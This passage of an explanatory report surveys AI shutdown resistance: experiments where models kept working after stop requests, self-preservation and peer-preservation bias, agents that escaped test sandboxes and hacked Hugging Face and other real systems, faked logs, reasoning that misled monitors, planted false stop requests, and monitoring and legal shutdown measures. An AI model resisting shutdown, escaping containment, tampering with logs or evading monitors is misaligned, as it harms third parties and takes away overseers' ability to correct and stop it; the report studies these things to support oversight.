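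One reply is that the instrumental argument applies even to an agent with a temporary goal. If an operator tells an agent to move a company's records to a new database overnight, a shutdown at midnight would leave the work unfinished. Developers also reward models for completing long tasks. If a stopped run earns no reward in training, and a model can sometimes keep its run going, training will favour models that do so.

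Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a more formal reply. Training shows only how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, so many different goals could explain the same behaviour. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or move among nine states, each of which it can return to indefinitely. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of the nine states produces a goal that fits the training equally well but makes a patient agent avoid shutdown. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that do not. If all these goals are equally likely, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of accepting shutdown.

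The argument's weak point is its assumption that the goals are equally likely. Thorstad argues that modern models apply what they learn to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to follow reasonable requests may follow a shutdown request even if it has never seen one before.

Thorstad is right that training makes some goals much more likely than others, so the figure of one in ten should not be taken as an estimate for any real model. But a model can also apply what it learned in training where it shouldn't. One that has learned to work around error messages, missing files and expired passwords may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle to its task. Developers train the same model both to follow requests and to overcome obstacles, and no theorem predicts which it will do when the two conflict.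 Tests on real models are better evidence, and some models have hindered a shutdown in these tests.

The size of the incentive also matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may tend to keep its options open without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. A model that delays a shutdown by a minute to save its work has only a mild incentive, and an operator can deal with it by using a switch that doesn't need the model's cooperation. An equally mild incentive is much more dangerous in a system that can copy itself, falsify its logs or persuade the operator not to use the switch.

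## What models do when told they will be shut down

In 2025 researchers began testing whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down in the middle of a task. Some models hindered or avoided the shutdown in most runs. But adding a few words to the instructions could nearly eliminate this behavior, so researchers still disagree about its cause.

### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In more than 100,000 trials, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model answered more problems anyway.

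According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions did not ask them to allow it. When the user's message asked them to allow it, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the message added that this applied even if a task was unfinished, and fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

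Thorstad objects that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, in a single task where resisting could not hurt anyone. This is a good reason not to treat the results as typical of AI systems. But Grok 4 resisted in one run out of 50 even after a very clear instruction, which is a high failure rate for an emergency stop.

*The Law of Stop* reports that models consistently resisted more when the shutdown instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. A system prompt holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and developers generally train models to put it above a user's message, so moving the instruction there should have made models more obedient.

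### Google DeepMind's re-test

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test at Google DeepMind and ran it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except accepting the shutdown at once as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early.

| Situation | Runs | Accepted at once |
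|---|---:|---:|
| No instruction about shutdown | 1,000 | 7% |
| The user had asked the model to allow a shutdown | 1,000 | 84% |
| The user had also said that shutdown comes before the maths, and how to comply | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the shutdown would wipe the model and a newer one would replace it | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown came after the maths was finished | 1,000 | 100% |

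OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also accepted every shutdown in the last three situations, in about 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication on o4-mini, likewise found that clearer instructions removed the resistance.

If the model resisted 0.3% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without resisting, so a perfect score over 1,000 runs does not show that it never resists. At that rate, a company that stopped 100,000 agents a year could expect 300 of them to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the resistance might return with more runs or a modified test.

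Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is that Gemini had two instructions from the same user, to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which took priority. They also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. In 33% of the failures under the original instructions, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Once the user had asked it to allow a shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the model considered this possibility in 89% of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, and the player assumes that this is another puzzle.

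Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and found that they reduced resistance without always ending it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own test and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts, and both think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. News coverage such as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* spoke of a "survival drive", but Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to one. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* concludes that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result.

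Palisade's researchers add that somebody can always find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next situation. The same is partly true of prompts that produce a behaviour, so it matters how long researchers searched for them. Palisade's researchers say they found resistance to shutdown in roughly the second set-up they tried.

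### A robot dog and a role swap

Palisade Research's February 2026 paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog on patrol and could see through its camera. When the model saw a person press a large red shutdown button, it hindered the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation but did not eliminate the behaviour. With only ten physical trials, the true physical rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The experiment shows that the behaviour can occur in robots as well as in maths problems on a screen, but not how common it is in robots.

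In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for survival without staging a shutdown. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered each of 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, and the two systems' test scores stayed the same. If a model calls a two-point gain too small to justify switching when it is the old system, but decisive when it is the new one, only its role can explain the difference.

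This reversal occurred in more than 40% of scenarios for 13 of the 23 models. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Reasoning for longer usually lowered the rate. An open OpenAI model reversed itself 69.8% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest. The bias was also weaker when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of the same system.

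However, the models only gave opinions and did not have to act on them. The prompts also assign the model a side, and a model told to sell one product in one conversation and a rival product in the next will contradict itself without preferring either. The results are therefore stronger evidence against asking a deployed model whether to retire it than evidence that it would resist retirement.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

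The largest recent study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on more realistic work. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons. The researchers took records of AI agents working on software, cut each record off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request at ten positions each, for a total of 63,000 trials. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget.

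A real agent has reason to doubt such a request, because an attacker could have written it. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They also ran trials without the tool, 300 per model on each of two sets of tasks. The table gives the share of requests each model did not obey.

| Model | Fixing bugs | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions | Command-line tasks, no signature tool |
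|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

These failures are milder than the ones Palisade measured. A model failed if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or kept working. The test included no shutdown mechanism for the model to interfere with, so an operator could still stop a model that failed by ending its computation. The low rates for Grok 4.6 therefore don't prove that xAI has fixed what Palisade found in Grok 4.

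Without the signature tool, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model carried on with its task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures. The budget warning had the highest failure rates, at 20.6% on the bug-fixing tasks and 31.1% on the command-line ones. Even with the tool available, Kimi K3 treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

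The tool probably wasn't the only reason for the lower rates, since the models that had it also had instructions naming the trusted operator and an explicit way to stop. But Biyani and colleagues found another reason to want signatures, which is that an attacker can stop a model that obeys any message telling it to stop. They hid a false stop request in files and search results that the agents read, 32 times for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 15 times, Fable 5 once, and Qwen never.

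### Survival, zeal or confusion

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why models resist shutdown, and each predicts different behavior. A model might value its own continued operation, put too much weight on finishing its task, or not understand which instruction takes priority.

| Result | Valuing survival | Zeal to finish | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini accepts shutdown once the maths is done | Does not predict it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
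| A threat to wipe and replace the model makes no difference | Does not predict it | Fits | Fits |
| A clear order of priority ends the resistance | Fits only if the preference is weak | Fits only if the zeal is weak | Predicts it |
| Models confirm that a stop request is genuine, then carry on to finish the work | Fits | Predicts it | Does not predict it |
| Models hinder their replacement with no task at stake | Predicts it | Does not predict it | Does not predict it |

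The best evidence for zeal is that some models kept working after checking the signature. In the sessions from real developers, 60.8% of failures came after the tool had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked for a delay because its finished fix was "unsubmitted". In the bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end, as expected if a nearly finished job is harder to abandon.

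Confusion still explains much of this behavior. In the command-line tasks, the models said the request looked suspicious in 38.6% of the failures, and most of these were Qwen's. Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, but it should have risen if zeal were the cause. A model's stated reason may also not be the real one, and the models gave no reason in more than half of the failures on bug-fixing tasks.

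There is some evidence that models act out of a desire to survive, though less than for the other explanations. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had exactly the same priorities. Most of them still took harmful action to hinder the replacement. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the new model. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but the experiment could not separate them.

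It may be more useful for an operator to know whether instructions can fix the problem. One critic in the same discussion argued that theorists had predicted exactly this zeal for a task, since avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and that nobody can list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that if developers can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also tell it that human control comes first, and that the frightening case is a model with long-term goals nobody gave it. The evidence so far supports the researcher's reply for a single, foreseeable behaviour such as resisting shutdown, but there is much less evidence about shortcuts that nobody has thought to forbid.

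### Protecting other models

A model might also hinder another model's shutdown, which Potter, Crispino and colleagues call "peer preservation" in a March 2026 paper on frontier models. This would be a problem for any company that uses one AI system to supervise another, because the supervisor might fail to report or stop a faulty system. The supervisor might protect the other system because it is determined to complete its task and needs that system's help, or because it imitates the loyalty in human writing. A wish to survive could not directly explain this behavior, since the supervisor is in no danger.

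Migliarini and colleagues found a related bias when they used real models' published test scores. The models favored others from their own product line, which the researchers call "identity-driven tribalism." A company that asks a model to choose between the model's successor and a competitor's product should therefore not assume the model is neutral.

### Resistance as a side effect of training

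Developers could also create resistance by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched automatically for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. They trained a small model on each dataset of about 150 questions and answers, asked the model questions about the target behaviour and had another AI model score the replies. They kept a dataset only if it clearly increased the behaviour, looked natural and did not reveal its effect.

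They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, one of which was resisting shutdown. Many also affected other models, including larger ones. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data induced, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A frontier model was correct in 86% of trials.

The search was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often a developer would come across such data by accident. The scores are also based on what the models wrote, and a small model that writes about refusing shutdown may not refuse it when acting as an agent. But such accidents do happen. Ye and colleagues report that a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that Anthropic discovered this only after release. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will still accept shutdown after further training,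 even on data unrelated to shutdown.

### The rules developers train into their models

The main developers have written rules about shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as ends in themselves. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate attempts to correct it or shut it down, though it may say that it disagrees. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal. A Microsoft model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027.

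Microsoft's ranking addresses the cause that the experiments support best. OpenAI's ban on self-preservation for its own sake would not, by itself, cover a model that hinders a shutdown to finish a user's maths problems, so OpenAI has to rely there on its other rules about following instructions and staying within limits.

A written rule has no effect on a model until developers train the model to follow it. They typically collect or generate situations where the rule applies, score the model's responses against it, adjust the weights to make good responses more likely, and then test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover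 much more than shutdown, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether Astra would stop when asked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses inside the company. In these cases it was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents did not involve a shutdown, but they show that the excessive focus on finishing a task described above also occurs in real work.

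Training a model to accept shutdown can conflict with training it to ignore attackers. Developers train agents to ignore instructions found in web pages and files, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of such attacks in its tests, up from 96.23%. A genuine stop request that arrives the same way may look like an attack. That may be why Fable 5, which almost never obeyed false stop requests, ignored 23% of genuine ones in command-line tasks when it had no way to check them. When it could check them with the signature tool, it obeyed them all.

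### Whether a model behaves differently outside a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

This could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the test would understate its resistance to shutdown. But Gemini often took Palisade's shutdown warning for a puzzle, so that test probably overstated its resistance. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

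One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how likely each of their transcripts was to be a test. The command-line transcripts averaged 0.975, while the sessions from real developers averaged 0.788, slightly below the 0.807 that the same judges gave to genuine transcripts in a reference set. Before the stop request, the developers' sessions averaged 0.430, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. These scores are the judges' estimates, and the tested models may have noticed more or less than the judges did.

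There was no simple relationship between how realistic the tasks were and how often the models disobeyed. They disobeyed most often in the command-line tasks, which were the easiest to recognise as tests, and least often in the bug-fixing tasks, which were almost as easy to recognise. The three sets of tasks also used different software and scoring rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of recognition.

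This test begins when the model is asked to stop, so even a perfectly realistic version would give a perfect score to a model that resisted by persuading its operator never to ask.

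## Noticing in time that a system must be stopped

Even a model that always obeys a request to stop will keep running until somebody makes the request. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent a weekend breaking into another company's systems while nobody at OpenAI knew. OpenAI could have ended their runs, but did not realise it needed to.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill on computers that were meant to have no internet access. They escaped this isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives dates for the agents' actions and for what the company noticed.

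| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
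| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again and began a new message board | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
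| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Staff began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines.

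By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, although nobody at OpenAI had stopped it. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators do not know why so many ended then. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with the safety organisation Redwood Research.

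On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had taken OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. They would probably have identified the attacker eventually, but it might have taken some time. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible, and that no law required OpenAI to disclose its part.

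There was plenty of activity to notice. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face when they already had the answers they needed, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. This is an extreme case of the persistence in finishing tasks that appears in shutdown experiments.

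### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before July. On 27 June, on-call staff traced the alert to agents that were using the internal service to pass notes and reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI did shut down the damaged service on 5 July. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later. But the leaders handling the incident did not know how the agents had been communicating, so they did not deal with the agents' behaviour.

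Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that an OpenAI team saw the message board on several occasions and decided not to halt the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI says more mildly that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's account of the events of 27 June supports much of the criticism, since staff identified the message board that day and let the test continue. Stopping that test would probably not have prevented the July attack, which came from tests that OpenAI started later, but a proper investigation might have.

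The danger was also easy to mistake for the test itself, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

There is little independent evidence about how OpenAI detected the incident. METR's investigators, who included Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at the company, but they concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July and did not examine detection. The account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

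OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but the last stop came ten days after the first. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. The company is now building tools that can find and halt all tests of a given kind at once. Faster tools would have shortened those ten days, but not the eight days that passed before anyone raised the alarm.

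### OpenAI's new stopping procedure

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The procedure has four steps, the last of which is unfinished:

1. A monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
2. The system notifies staff, with a target of 30 minutes after it picks up the activity. The most severe alerts page them at any hour.
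3. Staff may end the experiment. They are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
4. If nobody responds, software will end the test. OpenAI's eventual aim is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

The alert on 27 June correctly flagged the agents' misuse of the service, so a similar alert should now lead to a pause if the system rates it as severe.

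If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause will come within about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. On 19 July they reached OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. An hour may be too slow for a more capable system, or for one that needs only a single action to do harm.

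OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted during the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI was judging the monitor on an incident it had already studied closely, and it had used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

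Such a monitor can be misled by the reasoning of the model it checks. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor over the transcript, the monitor accepted this reasoning and missed the incident. The monitor caught the other incidents Anthropic tried it on, and a separate set of monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

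An agent may also tamper with the record that a monitor reads. METR found that agents had faked some of their recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring program, not a person. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that reach its monitors.

### Claude's actions on real websites

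In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal effects, and that it briefed the White House and notified each agency.

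In one case, Philadelphia police learned that an AI system had sent them a false tip only 81 days after it did so. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

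The spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented any harm. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent more than 11 weeks on a false lead. An off switch would have been little use, because sending a form takes a moment and the agent had probably finished the task long before anyone looked. Preventing such an action means blocking it in advance or restricting what the agent can reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the second approach and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

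Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of these behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Such an agent reports a finished task and gives no sign of difficulty, so somebody has to examine how it finished the task to notice the workaround.

Companies have sometimes learned of such behaviour by luck. Booth recounts that Anthropic found out its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when an internal copy of the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. One of the four hacking-test incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying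 their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically.

### Nine real alarms and a thousand false ones

Companies could notice more incidents by making their monitors more sensitive, but staff would then have to deal with more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, 10 of them dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

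| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor raises no alarm on 99.9% of harmless runs, yet only about one alarm in 112 is real. If staff spend 30 minutes on each alarm, they need about 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford that. The bigger problem is that a person who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may not check the next one carefully. OpenAI's rule does not prevent this, because it lets staff keep a test running if they decide the alarm is false.

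Catching more dangerous runs barely improves the odds that an alarm is real. If the monitor caught 99% of dangerous runs, there would be 9.9 real alarms a day among the same thousand false ones. Reducing the false alarms helps much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs, there would be 9 real alarms a day and 100 false ones.

A company could also send every flagged run to a second monitor. If the second monitor confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, staff receive about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, so almost half are real. The company then misses nearly two dangerous runs a day instead of one. This calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both monitors read a model's reasoning, and it repeatedly states that the model is in a simulation, both may treat that as true.

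Anthropic's search for past incidents suggests that serious ones may be far rarer than 10 in a million. The company used a simple filter to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The filter was deliberately broad and the transcripts were old, so this ratio is not the false-alarm rate of a live monitor. But at one incident per 120 million transcripts, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of transcripts would produce about 120,000 false alarms for each real incident.

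A large incident is much easier to detect than these figures imply. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each agent, and the chances were independent, it would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one, and would have flagged about seven on average. Seven alarms from one test would stand out among a thousand scattered ones if staff grouped alarms by source. A single agent acting alone, as in each of Anthropic's four incidents, is the hardest to detect.

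### Automatic shutdown

If software stopped every flagged run, stops would not depend on a person staying alert or answering a page. In the example, the software would stop 9 dangerous runs and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. Stopping them all is worthwhile if an unstopped dangerous run does more than about 111 times as much harm as a mistaken stop (1,000 divided by 9).

Tests easily meet that condition. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, and the company can run the test again, whereas the July tests led to a break-in at another company. The case is weaker for an agent that manages a hospital's supplies, because a mistaken stop could hurt people. A company could shut tests down fully. For agents that others depend on, it could use milder measures, such as blocking one action or cutting off internet access until a person has looked into the problem. OpenAI says it is working towards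 tiered responses of this kind.

Anthropic already has a narrow automatic stop, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a testing environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. For a system that works faster than people, stopping first and alerting afterwards is safer than OpenAI's current order, though it would cause more disruption if applied to ordinary work.

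With an automatic stop, people let a machine decide when to stop a system and keep the right to reverse that decision afterwards. An attacker who learned what triggers the monitor could also plant that trigger in web pages or files to shut down other people's agents, just as false stop requests halted some models in shutdown experiments.

People would still have to decide when to restart. With a thousand mistaken stops a day, they would be under pressure to restart runs quickly, and might not first find out what had set off the alarm. OpenAI's staff had two days to investigate before they restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and they still missed the message board.

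## Who may order a shutdown

A company needs no one's permission to switch off a model it runs. The law matters when the company refuses, does not believe anything is wrong, or has no control over the machines. No American official has clear authority to order a shutdown in those cases, and by early December 2026 neither Congress nor California had passed a law creating that authority.

### What American officials can do now

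Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Officials have emergency powers over electricity, communications and exports, but Congress created them for other purposes.

The main federal power over electricity in an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is a power to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that it lets the Department of Energy order "temporary" connections of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. Under an order of 18 May 2026, the grid operator PJM may direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. An AI system in a data centre would keep running on that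 backup power. By July the department had issued six such authorisations to two grid operators, neither of which had needed to use them, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

An administration could try to stretch the law. One has already used section 202(c) to keep a Michigan coal plant open after regulators decided it wasn't needed. Opponents sued, but the plant kept running while the case proceeded, so a legally doubtful order can still take effect if the company obeys it. Using a power to order connections as grounds for ordering a disconnection would stretch the law much further, and a utility might well wait for a court ruling before complying. Nobody has tested the limits of federal authority over data centres either. Ari Peskoe, an electricity lawyer at Harvard, told E&E News that he expects courts to settle the conflicts between state and federal regulators.

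The law on networks is no better suited to the problem. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Thefts from hospitals by an AI agent would be very unlikely to count as either. Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers to force a network disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both".

US officials have no general power to make an AI company shut down a model. Many companies let US agencies preview their models, but no law requires this, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes an unpublished Trump administration framework as de facto licensing of models and says it is unclear which models the framework covers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to get two Anthropic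 models withdrawn. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as an awkward use of the law.

### Why the courts are the realistic route

If a company will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the government would have to go to court. It would need a defendant (such as the data centre's operator), a legal claim (such as computer fraud), and evidence that waiting would cause serious harm. A federal judge can then issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side first. The order normally lasts up to 14 days.

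The government has stopped harmful software this way before. In April 2011 a judge in Connecticut let it replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked personal computers, and send the program on those computers a command to stop. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the replacement servers had to keep sending the command. The case is encouraging because the court acted quickly under existing law. But investigators already knew which servers to seize, and the software could not detect the legal action and respond by arguing against it or moving elsewhere.

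Gathering evidence could take much longer than signing an order. In the Brown University scenario, the operator could show the judge the agent's false logs, believing them to be true, so the government would need evidence from another source.

An ordinary lawsuit would be far too slow. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres, asking a court to shut them down until the company had the right permits. Coleman (2026) reports that two months later the Justice Department moved to intervene and have the case dismissed. The suit concerns air pollution, not dangerous AI, but the federal government may side with a data centre in a dispute over its power supply.

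### The AI Kill Switch Act

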